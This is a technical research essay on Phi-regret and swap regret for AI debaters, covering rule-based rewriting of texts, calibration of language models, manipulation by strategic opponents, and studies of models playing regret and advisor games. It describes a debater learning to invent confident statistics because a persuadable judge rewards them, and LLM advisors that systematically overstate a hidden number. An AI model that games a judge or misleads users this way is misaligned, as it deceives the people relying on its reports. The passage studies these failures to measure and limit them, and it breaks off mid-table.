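Playing a fixed point makes the player's payoff equal to the learner's, as in Blum and Mansour's reduction. The learner's external regret compares that payoff with the payoff of the best single remap in $\Phi$, so it equals the player's $\Phi$-regret. If the learner runs Hedge over a list of $K$ remaps, $\Phi$-regret is at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$.

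The method generalises the earlier reductions by Blum and Mansour and by Stoltz and Lugosi. Chen and colleagues' algorithm follows the same pattern with single replacements and constant remaps. Gordon and colleagues extend the method to games in which a strategy is a point in a convex set, such as a division of money among stocks.

### Does the player have to find a fixed point?

Hazan and Kale prove that computing fixed points is unavoidable in such games, because any efficient learner with low $\Phi$-regret can be turned into an efficient method for finding them. Suppose someone wants to find a fixed point of a map $\phi$ using a learner with low regret against $\phi$. In each round, they look at the point $x$ the learner chose. If $\phi(x)$ is more than $\epsilon$ away from $x$, they give the learner a payoff function that is zero at $x$ and rises at rate 1 in the direction of $\phi(x)$.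 The learner earns nothing, but moving to $\phi(x)$ would have earned more than $\epsilon$. If this happened in every round, the learner's regret would stay above $\epsilon$. So by the time its regret guarantee falls below $\epsilon$, the learner must have chosen a point that $\phi$ moves by at most $\epsilon$.

A learner who must announce a single point needs a fixed point of $\phi$, which is PPAD-hard to find for general continuous maps, so this requirement is a problem when $\Phi$ contains complicated maps. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, show that a learner who may randomise between points needs only an expected fixed point, which is a distribution over points whose average stays nearly the same when $\phi$ moves every point.

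For example, let $\phi$ send every number from 0 to 1/2 to 1, and every larger number up to 1 to 0, so that no number maps to itself. But if we pick 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, applying $\phi$ swaps the two outcomes and the average is still 1/2.

Expected fixed points are also easy to find. Start at any point $x_1$, apply $\phi$ repeatedly to get $x_2, x_3,\dots,x_k$, and pick one of these $k$ points at random. Applying $\phi$ to each point turns the list into $x_2,\dots,x_{k+1}$. The two lists differ only at their ends, so the average moves by $(x_{k+1}-x_1)/k$, which is small if $k$ is large. Zhang and colleagues prove that Gordon and colleagues' method still works with expected fixed points, and that the error adds to the regret. They also show that if the learner must announce single points instead of randomising, keeping regret low is PPAD-hard even for some fairly simple non-linear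 remaps.

For a plain list of $N$ actions, a strategy is already a distribution, and a player can find a fixed point by solving $N$ linear equations. Solving the equations is impossible with $10^{5000}$ texts, but the player can still find a fixed point by applying the remap repeatedly.

### A rewriting procedure for texts

Let $\Phi$ be a list of $K$ rewriting rules that a language model applies, such as "delete every quotation that is not in the source", "answer the strongest objection first" or "add a confident statistic". A rule may leave some texts unchanged. The debater keeps a Hedge weight for each rule rather than for each text. In every round it does the following.

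1. Write a first draft by any method.
2. Pick a whole number $n$ between 1 and $k$, with equal chances.
3. Apply $n-1$ rules to the draft one after another, drawing each rule with probability proportional to its weight, and submit the result.
4. Apply each of the $K$ rules separately to the submitted text, have the judge score the $K$ rewrites, and multiply each rule's weight by $e^{\eta}$ raised to the power of its score.

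Let $F_i$ be the expected payoff of the $i$th draft in a given round. The submitted text earns the average of $F_1,\dots,F_k$. If the debater had applied one more randomly drawn rule, it would have earned the average of $F_2,\dots,F_{k+1}$. The difference is $(F_{k+1}-F_1)/k$, which is at most $1/k$ because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hedge ensures that no single rule would have beaten the randomly drawn rule by more than $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$ per round. Adding the two gives

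$$\Phi\text{-regret}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}+\frac1k.$$

The earlier remap that replaces the truth with the falsehood, the falsehood with the hedge and the hedge with the truth shows where the $1/k$ comes from. Suppose this is the only rule, $k$ is 20 and the first draft is the truth. The 20 drafts contain the truth seven times, the falsehood seven times and the hedge six times. After the rule is applied to all of them, they contain the truth six times, the falsehood seven times and the hedge seven times. The net effect is to change one of the 20 drafts from the truth to the hedge, so the rule can gain at most 1/20.

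With 1,000 rules and $k=20$, the second term is 0.05. Bringing the first term down to 0.05 as well takes

$$T=\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{2\times0.05^2}\approx 1{,}400$$

rounds, for a total regret of 0.1. Neither the length of the texts nor the size of the vocabulary affects this number.

The rules can also depend on the question, unlike the earlier remaps of texts, and on whatever the opponent has already written, because the debater applies them only after seeing both. *Phi-Regret and Multicalibration*, a chapter of a 2026 tutorial, defines this contextual form of $\Phi$-regret. A debater who speaks second therefore doesn't need a policy that covers every possible opposing text.

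This procedure follows from the theory, and none of these papers tests it on a language model. It also does nothing to favor honesty. If "add a confident statistic" raises the judge's score whether or not the statistic is real, that rule gains weight, and the debater learns to invent statistics.

### How many judgements does it take?

Scoring 1,000 rewrites in each of 1,400 rounds takes about 1.4 million judgements. This bounds the expected regret against any rule named in advance. Since the debater sees only one randomly drawn text per round, some rule may look good in hindsight by luck. Allowing for that at most triples the first term of the bound, and bringing the term back down takes up to nine times as many rounds, or about 12 million judgements.

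Longer chains of rewrites reduce the number of judgements needed. With $k=100$, a total regret of 0.1 takes about 430 rounds and 430,000 judgements, but the debater rewrites each text about 50 times on average before submitting it.

The procedure can even work when the judge scores nothing except the submitted text. The debater applies $n$ rules instead of $n-1$, submits the result, and credits the score to the last rule it applied. It updates the weights with EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge. For $K$ options, EXP3 has an expected external regret of at most $\sqrt{2K\ln K/T}$. Leaving out the first draft and adding a later one changes the mix of submitted texts by at most $1/k$, so the expected regret against any one rule is at most

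$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{T}}+\frac1k.$$

For 1,000 rules, $k=20$ and a target of 0.1, this takes about 5.5 million debates with one judgement each. That is a lot of judging for humans, though a judge model could do it. Achieving low external regret over all texts with the same feedback would take about $10^{5006}$ rounds.

*Phi-Regret and Multicalibration* describes another method, by Farina and Perdomo, that uses forecasts instead of fixed points. The learner forecasts the payoffs and plays the best reply to its forecast. No remap improves on that reply under the forecast payoffs, so a remap can gain only where the forecast is wrong about it. It is therefore enough for the forecasts to be right, on average, about how much each remap in $\Phi$ would gain.

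A debater could apply this idea with a model that predicts the judge's scores. The debater would rewrite its text until no rule on the list raises the predicted score by more than, say, 0.05. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this takes at most 20 rewrites. If the predicted gains were right on average to within another 0.05, the debater's $\Phi$-regret would be at most 0.1. Keeping the predictions accurate against an opponent that adapts is hard. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm does this when the payoffs have a manageable number of dimensions, but the payoffs of $10^{5000}$ separate texts have too many.

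### Which larger classes of remaps remain affordable?

A list is the simplest choice of $\Phi$, but some infinite sets of remaps are also tractable if strategies have a compact description. For example, suppose a player plans yes-or-no answers to $N$ questions. (In the next few paragraphs, $N$ counts questions rather than texts.) The plan is a string of $N$ zeros and ones, and the payoff is a sum over questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues studied remaps that determine each new answer by looking up at most $k$ of the planned ones. "On question 7, give the opposite of the answer you planned for question 3" needs one look-up. Low regret against all such remaps takes $N^{O(k)}/\epsilon^2$ rounds. When $k=1$, the remaps are linear, meaning that each new answer is a weighted sum of old ones. When $k=N$, the set includes every remap, and the bound becomes exponential in $N$.

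Linear remaps have received the most attention. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient learner for them that works with any convex set of strategies. The obstacle was that it can be hard to tell whether a linear map sends every allowed strategy to an allowed strategy, as a legitimate remap must.

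*Beyond Normal Form*, another chapter of the tutorial, explains how the algorithm avoids this problem. The algorithm works with a larger, simpler set of maps that includes all the legitimate ones. For each map it considers, it searches for a strategy that the map leaves fixed. If it finds one, it can play that strategy safely, even if the map is not legitimate. If the search fails, it produces an allowed strategy that the map sends outside the allowed set, and the algorithm uses this to shrink the larger set of maps.

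For strategies with $d$ coordinates, this algorithm needs at least on the order of $d^8/\epsilon^2$ rounds. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ and proves that for some strategy sets no learner can do better in long games. With 100 coordinates, the number of rounds falls from $10^{16}/\epsilon^2$ to $10^4/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants.

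*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond linear remaps. It considers remaps in which each coordinate of the new strategy is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of the old strategy, such as the products of all pairs of coordinates. The dimension $k$ of such a class is the number of adjustable weights, which is 515,100 for 100 coordinates and remaps that use products of pairs.

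They prove that a number of rounds polynomial in $k$ and proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough, and that some classes of dimension $k$ require at least $\sqrt k/4$ rounds when the accuracy target is small enough. So, apart from the exact power of $k$, the dimension determines how quickly anyone can learn against an adversary. Anagnostides and colleagues, whose lower bound rules out efficient learning against all remaps, show that these finite-dimensional classes remain tractable even if payoffs are concave rather than linear in the strategy.

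These results would help a debater if the judge scored texts by adding up points for a modest number of features. Even then, a remap could correct false statements only if the features distinguished false statements from true ones.

One can also cover all the remaps of a list of $N$ actions but accept weaker guarantees for the complicated ones. Hait and colleagues measure the complexity of a remap $\phi$ by

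$$c_\phi=\min\{N-s,\ N-u+1\},$$

where $s$ is the number of actions that $\phi$ leaves alone and $u$ is the largest number that it sends to the same place. A constant remap has complexity 1, and so does a remap that replaces a single action. One that replaces ten actions among a thousand with ten different ones has complexity 10. Their algorithm limits the total gain from every remap to the order of $\sqrt{c_\phi T\ln N}$ at once, which matches the best known rates for external, internal and swap regret. For texts, however, the remap that corrects one lie in each of $10^{4000}$ phrasings has a complexity of about $10^{4000}$.

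The idea behind the algorithm is more useful here than the measure itself. Hait and colleagues give each remap a starting weight. The bound for a remap that starts with a share $\pi$ of the total weight contains $\ln(1/\pi)$ in place of the $\ln K$ that applies when all $K$ remaps start with equal weight. A developer could give half of the starting weight to the most important rule and divide the rest equally among the other 999. The logarithm for the favoured rule falls from 6.9 to 0.7, so with a suitable learning rate the first term of its bound reaches 0.05 in about 140 rounds instead of 1,400. The logarithm for each of the others rises only to 7.6. Hait and colleagues run several copies of Hedge with different learning rates and combine them, so no one has to choose a single rate for all the remaps.

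### When an action is a number

Restricting the payoffs can work as well as restricting the remaps. Suppose a policy attaches a probability to each claim it makes, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 otherwise. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* notes that swap regret is then exactly a measure of calibration:

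$$\sum_{p}(\text{share of rounds with stated probability } p)\times(p-\text{share of those claims that were true})^2.$$

If the policy's stated confidence is 90% in half of all rounds, and 70% of those claims are true, this adds $0.5\times0.2^2=0.02$ to its swap regret. Low swap regret is a form of honesty here, because the penalty depends on the facts rather than on a judge who could be persuaded. But it covers only stated confidence, and only for claims whose truth eventually becomes known.

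Many other penalties for a single number are convex, including the absolute error, which rewards a forecaster for reporting the median of what it expects. The simplest way to keep swap regret low is to allow only $m$ evenly spaced numbers. Rounding then adds at most about $T/m$ to the total regret. A larger $m$ reduces this error but leaves fewer rounds for each number, so a remap can gain more from luck, on the order of $\sqrt{mT}$ in total. Choosing $m=T^{1/3}$ balances the two and gives total swap regret on the order of $T^{2/3}$, which was the best general bound known until 2026.

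The new algorithm adjusts the grid spacing each round. The grid is fine when the outcome is predictable, because rounding would then be the main source of error, and coarse when the outcome is uncertain and chance matters more than rounding. This reduces total swap regret to the order of $\sqrt T\log T$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed for an average swap regret of 0.01 falls from about a million to about ten thousand.

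### Can a strategic opponent manipulate the learner?

Restricting $\Phi$ can also remove the protection that full swap regret provides against an opponent who knows how the debater learns and plans ahead to steer it. In a zero-sum game, such steering gains the opponent little, because low external regret already secures the debater nearly as much as the game allows against a perfect opponent. But the opponent may have an aim other than winning, like the latent objectives that Holland and colleagues describe. In the next table, the opponent has two moves, and each cell gives the debater's payoff followed by the opponent's.

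| Debater's argument | Against move 1 | Against move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Truth | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Falsehood | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 |

The opponent earns most when it makes move 2 while the debater argues the falsehood. If the opponent openly committed to a fixed mix of moves and the debater chose the best reply, the opponent could earn at most 0.5. This is because the falsehood is a best reply only if the opponent makes move 2 at most half of the time, and hedging also gives the opponent 0.5.

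Suppose the debater always plays the argument with the highest total payoff so far, as the Hedge algorithm nearly does in a long game. The opponent makes move 1 for 500 rounds and then move 2 for another 500.

- **Rounds 1 to 500.** The debater hedges. By the end, the totals are 300 for hedging, 250 for the falsehood and 0 for the truth.
- **Rounds 501 to 600.** Hedging now earns nothing, but its total is still the highest, so the debater continues to hedge. The falsehood catches up at round 600.
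- **Rounds 601 to 1,000.** The debater argues the falsehood. The truth would earn twice as much, but its total catches up only at the very end.

The opponent averages 0.7 per round and the debater averages 0.5. No fixed argument would have scored more for the debater, so its external regret is zero. Yet it argued a falsehood for 400 rounds in which the truth would have won every time. Its swap regret is 0.2, the gain from replacing the falsehood with the truth.

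A debater with no swap regret cannot be steered like this. Each argument it played must have been a best reply to the opponent's average behaviour over the rounds in which that argument was used, or the debater would have gained by replacing it. So in those rounds the opponent earned no more than it could have earned by openly committing to the same average behaviour, and here that commitment would earn at most 0.5. Since this holds for every argument, it holds for the whole game. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues trace this link between swap regret and manipulation to work by Deng, Schneider and Sivan in 2019.

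If strategies have a compact description, a learner can get the same protection much more efficiently. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* introduced profile swap regret for this purpose. Suppose each player's strategy is a list of numbers, and the payoffs depend on products of one player's numbers with the other's. Both players' average payoffs then depend only on a table of the average of each product over all rounds. Many different histories produce the same table. Profile swap regret is how far the learner fell short of best replies in whichever of those histories is most favourable to the learner. If it is zero, the table could have come from a learner who always gave a best reply, and the argument against manipulation applies again.

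Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues keep both profile swap regret and linear swap regret low with an older method called response-based approachability.

1. Keep a running total $U$ of the difference between the actual table entries and those of an imaginary player who always gives a best reply.
2. Before each round, find the strategy that does most to keep $U$ from growing, whatever the opponent does, together with the opponent's most damaging move.
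3. Play that strategy. Let the imaginary player give a best reply to the most damaging move.
4. Observe the opponent's real move and update $U$.

The choice in step 2 ensures that each update is either at right angles to $U$ or points partly back towards zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of $U$ after $T$ rounds therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the average difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The actual table thus approaches one that a player could have produced with best replies alone. The method also extends to the finite-dimensional remaps of Zhang and colleagues, but the best rate requires first changing coordinates, which may be slow to compute.

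For a plain list of actions, the table records the opponent's average behavior when the learner played each action. Swap regret uses only this information, so profile swap regret is identical to swap regret in this case. Profile swap regret therefore offers no advantage to a debater whose actions are unrelated strings of text.

A list of rewriting rules gives partial protection. In the example, the rule "replace the falsehood with the truth" would be enough, because the debater's regret against it is 0.2. An opponent can still exploit any profitable replacement that the list omits.

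### Which remaps matter for honesty?

The earlier bound on dishonest play, $\epsilon/g$, uses only one remap, the one that corrects every dishonest text. If that remap is on the list, low $\Phi$-regret limits lying as strictly as low swap regret does. With 1,000 rules and $k=200$, the rewriting procedure reaches a regret of 0.01 in about 138,000 rounds, compared with about $10^{1082}$ rounds for TreeSwap. The procedure also needs about 138 million judgements, and neither of its counts includes an allowance for luck in hindsight.

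But to carry out this remap, someone has to recognise every lie and know the truth. A developer with a rule that did this could apply it to everything the model writes, and wouldn't need a learning algorithm. $\Phi$-regret is useful for less reliable rules, when the developer trusts the judge to reward the changes that improve a text.

Such rules limit only the deception that they remove. Suppose that "delete every quotation that is not in the source" is the only rule on the list that removes any. If deleting invented quotations raises the payoff by 0.2 on average, a regret of 0.01 limits texts that contain them to 5% of play. It places no limit on real quotations taken out of context, because the rule leaves those texts unchanged. As the debater learns to avoid the lies that the rules can repair, the remaining lies will increasingly be ones that no rule on the list removes. The rule may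 also make honest texts slightly clumsier. If this lowers their payoff by 0.01 on average, the limit rises from 5% to 9.5%, by the earlier formula $(\epsilon+h)/(g+h)$.

The developer writes the list of remaps, so it reflects the kinds of deception the developer has thought of. A language model then applies each rule, and the guarantee concerns the rewrites it actually produces. If the model treats a false claim as true, the rule "correct every false statement" leaves that claim in place. Using a separate model for the rewriting would help only where the two models make different mistakes.

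The developer can also use the list to constrain the debater. If the first draft is honest and no rule makes an honest text dishonest, the debater never submits a lie, however gullible the judge is. But it may lose to an opponent who lies, and its low regret doesn't account for dishonest rewrites that would have won. It is also easier to ensure that a rule always preserves honesty when the rule is "shorten the introduction" than when it is "make the argument more persuasive".

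Rules that make small edits can fail to remove lies that support one another. Suppose an argument claims that a bridge's steel dates from 1950, and three later paragraphs depend on that date. The debater would win by correcting all four passages, but correcting only the date makes the text inconsistent, and the judge marks it down. If every rule changes one passage at a time, the debater can have no $\Phi$-regret and still tell the lie in every debate, so the list also needs rules that rewrite the whole argument. Adding every combination of two rules to a list of 1,000 only doubles the number of rounds for the first term, to about 2,800, because $\ln K^2=2\ln K$. But the debater would then have to write and score a million rewrites in each round.

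The same is true of much larger lists. There are about $10^{150}$ possible rewriting instructions of 30 tokens, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 345. With $k=20$ and full feedback, reaching a regret of 0.1 against all of them would take about 69,000 rounds. No one could score $10^{150}$ rewrites even once, so a debater would again need an oracle to get this guarantee, but one that finds the best instruction instead of the best text.

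## How can a trained model be tested for profitable remaps, and what has been found?

After training a model, a developer no longer needs a learning algorithm to find out whether simple changes would improve its answers. The model, the judge and the pool of questions are fixed, so each rewriting rule has a single average gain, which the developer can estimate from a sample.

1. Draw questions at random and have the model answer them, against an opponent if the game has one.
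2. Apply each rule separately to each answer.
3. Have the judge score the original answers and the rewrites.
4. For each rule, average the change in score over all the questions.

A rule with a clearly positive average is a profitable remap. If the list contains none, the model has low $\Phi$-regret for that list.

With many rules, luck can make a profitable one look useless. Each change in score lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a rule's true gain exceeds its measured gain over $n$ questions by more than 0.05 is at most $e^{-0.05^2n/2}$. The chance that this happens to any of 1,000 rules is at most 1,000 times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

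$$n=\frac{2\ln(1{,}000/0.05)}{0.05^2}\approx 7{,}900.$$

If none of 1,000 rules gains anything on 7,900 questions, the developer can be 95% confident that none has a true gain above 0.05. The test takes 7.9 million rewrites because each rule is applied to each question. Testing a million rules would take only about 13,400 questions, but more than 13 billion rewrites.

A limit of $\epsilon = 0.05$ is still loose. If honest texts earn $g = 0.2$ more than their dishonest versions, the bound $\epsilon/g$ allows lies in up to 25% of answers. Lowering the bound to 5% requires testing to within 0.01, which takes about 198,000 questions.

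A developer can test more directly for flaws that a rule can recognise. The rule "delete every quotation that is not in the source" changes an answer only if it contains an invented quotation, so the developer can count the changed answers. The change in score then shows whether the judge rewards invented quotations.

Like any guarantee of low $\Phi$-regret, the test covers only the rules on the list. A developer can ask a language model to read the answers and suggest more rules, but must test them on fresh questions, because a rule written to fix particular answers will look good on those answers even if it doesn't help on others. The test also doesn't account for opponents that adapt later, such as a critic that learns to rebut an argument that now wins.

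### Calibration as a remap test

Stated probabilities are the best-studied case, because the remaps are simple and the facts determine the score. Under the squared penalty described earlier, swap regret measures miscalibration. For example, if events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen half the time, remapping 70% to 50% lowers the average penalty from 0.29 to 0.25.

The squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, or proper loss, which means that a forecaster who believes an event has probability $p$ expects the lowest penalty from saying $p$. The log loss, or cross-entropy, is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and developers use it to pretrain language models.

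The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so low swap regret under this rule would require exaggeration.

A loss is strictly proper if, when the true probability is $p$, forecasting $p$ gives a lower expected loss than any other forecast. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, under such a loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remap of its forecasts lowers the expected loss. Replacing a forecast with the actual frequency of the outcome when that forecast is made lowers the loss if the two differ, and no remap helps if every forecast already matches its frequency. Foster and Vohra had shown this equivalence for squared loss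 and remaps that change a single forecast.

Real networks are only roughly calibrated, and they can't easily compute a remap that changes 70% to 50% but leaves 70.1% alone. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also consider gradual remaps, in which the adjustments to two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. Let $G$ be the most that any gradual remap lowers the average squared penalty. To measure miscalibration, multiply each outcome's difference from its forecast by a weight between −1 and 1 that also varies gradually with the forecast, and average the results. The largest average that any choice of weights can produce is the smooth calibration error, $C$. They prove that

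$$C^2\le G\le 2C.$$

If the forecaster in the example always says 70%, $C$ is 0.2 and $G$ is 0.04, so the lower bound is exact. If no gradual remap can reduce a forecaster's penalty by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

### Why ordinary training may remove these remaps

A neural network can apply a gradual remap to its own output with a few extra layers. If training has already made all improvements this simple, no profitable gradual remap remains, and the network is close to calibrated even though nobody trained it for calibration. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for calibration in real networks and prove it in an idealised case. Suppose training finds the network that minimises squared penalty plus $\lambda$ times complexity, and adding a remap raises complexity by at most 1. Then no gradual remap can lower the penalty by more than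 $\lambda$, because the remapped network would then have a lower total than the minimum.

The argument fails for models that can't represent their own remaps. In one example with logistic regression, half the cases have outcome 0 and a measurement spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have outcome 1 and a measurement spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when the measurement is below −1, 1/2 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, so most of its forecasts between −1 and 1 are too low or too high. Remapping the forecasts to the three correct values would lower the loss, but the result would no longer be a logistic curve.

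The argument also concerns the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly. This left remaps that would have lowered their loss on new images, and many of the classifiers were badly calibrated. Large language models are trained on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on training data and new data.

### Which remaps matter to the user?

Some users don't need full calibration. Suppose a model gives half of all bridges a 20% chance of failing and the other half a 40% chance, but the true rate is 30% in both groups. An owner who repairs every bridge with a stated risk above 10% makes the right decision each time. An owner whose threshold is 25% wrongly leaves the first group unrepaired. If a failure costs 1 and a repair costs 0.25, this owner would save 0.05 on each of those bridges by remapping "leave" to "repair", so the owner's swap regret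 is 0.025 averaged over all bridges.

*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) uses this difference to avoid the slow convergence of calibration against an adaptive adversary. For forecasts of a single number, its method keeps the average swap regret of every user who acts on the forecasts to the order of $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, without needing to know the users' payoffs. No forecaster can guarantee calibration that quickly.

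*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) relies on a form of decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average over the rounds in which they lead a user to a given action. An evaluator who knows what users will do with a model's probabilities can therefore check one average per action instead of one per stated probability. The paper also extends the approach to risk-averse users.

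### What happens in language models

A language model usually answers without stating a probability, but its confidence shows in how often it gives the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the most common answer's share of the responses as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if the most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

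The matching remaps change the probability of every text with the most common meaning by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence. To lower confidence from 70% to 60%, for example, a remap multiplies the probability of each such text by about 0.64 and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such remap lowers its log loss. The number of possible texts doesn't matter, because a remap needs only one factor for each level of confidence.

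A language model writes one token at a time, so it can carry out such a remap only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how its possible answers are distributed across different meanings. The researchers therefore predicted that base models, which have had only pretraining, would be calibrated when they answer directly. They expected that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning could disrupt this calibration.

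More than 650 evaluations supported these predictions. They covered models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

- **Base models answering directly** were nearly all well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.
- **Base models reasoning step by step** were underconfident on mathematics. On the easier problem set, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples.
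- **Instruction-tuned models**, which developers train further to follow requests, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one that also went through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Fine-tuning on examples still uses the log loss, which is a proper loss, but the preference objective is not.

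If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, low swap regret requires overconfidence. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and these are also the chances that each is right. The model earns $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ on average. Replacing the second answer with the first raises this to 0.7. A model with no regret therefore gives the first answer every time, so its confidence, measured by how often it repeats an answer, is 100%, while its accuracy is 70%. It has not stated a false probability, but the spread of its answers no longer shows how likely they are to be wrong. To preserve that information, a developer would have to ask the model for a probability as well and score it with a proper loss.

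These findings concern confidence measured by repeated sampling, not by asking the model how sure it is. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often repeats the mistake. Parts of their explanation remain unproved, including the assumption that pretraining removes every remap that is easy to learn.

### Transformers trained on regret

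Chen and colleagues did not measure regret in their debate experiment, but other researchers have measured it in language models playing simple numerical games. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models of that period the payoffs of every action in all past rounds, then asked for a probability for each action in the next round, without mentioning regret.

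In most games, the models' average external regret fell over time, though often slowly. In 500-round games with random payoffs, where GPT-4o saw only each action's running total, its total regret grew roughly as $t^{0.85}$, compared with $t^{0.6}$ for a standard algorithm. At these rates, playing ten times as long cuts average regret by about 29% for GPT-4o and 60% for the algorithm.

GPT-4 did badly against an opponent that always penalised the action GPT-4 had made more likely. The researchers found no reliable sign that its average regret fell in these games. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to minimise regret directly on random payoff sequences, without examples of good play. These networks did about as well as standard algorithms, including in the games where GPT-4 had done badly. The researchers studied only external regret and left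 swap regret and debate for later research.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the method to swap regret. The network has the structure of Blum and Mansour's reduction, but an attention head, a component that combines information from earlier inputs, replaces each copy of Hedge. A final layer computes the stationary distribution. Each head receives the scaled payoffs for all the copies, not only those for the copy it replaces. The training loss is the square of the reduction's total regret on random inputs.

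They prove that the gradient of this loss is zero when each head runs a version of Hedge with a learning rate on the order of $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Training that starts at these settings would therefore stay there. The theorem doesn't show that these settings are the best or that training from another starting point would reach them.

Park and Ozdaglar trained networks from random settings, with three actions and 20 rounds, then had them play each other at a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. The table shows how much a player could have gained by replacing one action with another.

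| Method | Largest gain after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities throughout | 0.1111 |
| Trained network | 0.0627 |
| Blum and Mansour's reduction with Hedge | 0.0617 |

The trained network nearly matched the algorithm, but only after the researchers tripled its learning rate to correct for a difference between training and play. Without the correction, the gain was 0.0968. Allowing every remap instead of a single replacement raised the corrected network's gain from 0.0627 to 0.0956.

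This design is very far from a text generator. With three actions, the network has 117 adjustable numbers, but the count grows as the fourth power of the number of actions. A thousand actions would require about a trillion adjustable numbers, and $10^{5000}$ texts would require about $10^{20000}$. The design would be practical for choosing among ten instructions, as discussed earlier, which would require 11,100. The network also needs full feedback.

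*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses a regret signal to fine-tune a language model. A poker solver calculates how much better or worse each action would do than the current mix of actions, and these differences are used as rewards. Poker suits this method because a player has only a few options at each decision and a solver can evaluate them all.

### Advisors that gain from exaggeration

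Low regret and honesty can conflict when one player reports information that the other can't check. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in a game of this kind, which the economists Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982. An advisor sees a number $\omega$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and sends a message to a user, who then chooses an action between 0 and 1. The user wants the action to equal $\omega$, but the advisor wants it to equal $\omega+b$. Each player's penalty is the squared distance between the chosen action and the one they wanted.

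If users believed exact numbers, the advisor would overstate them, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium when $b$ is positive. In the most informative equilibrium, the advisor reveals only which interval contains $\omega$. For $b=0.12$, the intervals are 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1, and the user chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. An advisor who sees exactly 0.26 wants the action to be 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the advisor prefers 0.13 after seeing a lower number and 0.63 after seeing a higher one. No remap of the messages would therefore benefit the advisor, so its swap regret is zero.

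Instead, the models usually reported $\omega+b$, so with $b=0.12$ a model that saw 0.50 would report 0.62. At this value of $b$, their messages averaged 0.815 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), compared with 0.183 in the equilibrium. The average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which often failed to follow the required format. Asking the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

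The models did not lose any payoff by revealing so much. The user in this benchmark is a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it learns to subtract $b$ and recovers $\omega$ almost exactly. For $b=0.12$, the advisor's penalty is then about $b^2=0.0144$, compared with 0.0496 in the equilibrium.

The researchers also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. With this hint, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The hint raised the advisor's penalty in 29 of 32 combinations of model and $b$.

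An error in the scoring software nearly hid this result. The software read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and classified GPT-5.5 as dividing the range into only two parts when $b$ was 0.01, although 80% of GPT-5.5's messages followed the correct division into seven. The researchers found the error by checking the messages directly. A remap test also depends on automatic scoring, so the same check makes sense there.

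The models reveal more than the equilibrium does, but that does not make them honest. If the reported number is a claim about $\omega$, it is false, and a user who believed it would choose exactly the action the advisor wants. The next table gives the advisor's penalty for three ways of reporting when $b=0.12$, ignoring cases near the ends of the range.

| Advisor reports | User subtracts 0.12 | User believes the number | User has relearned the advisor's rule |
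|---|---|---|---|
| The true number | 0.0576 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
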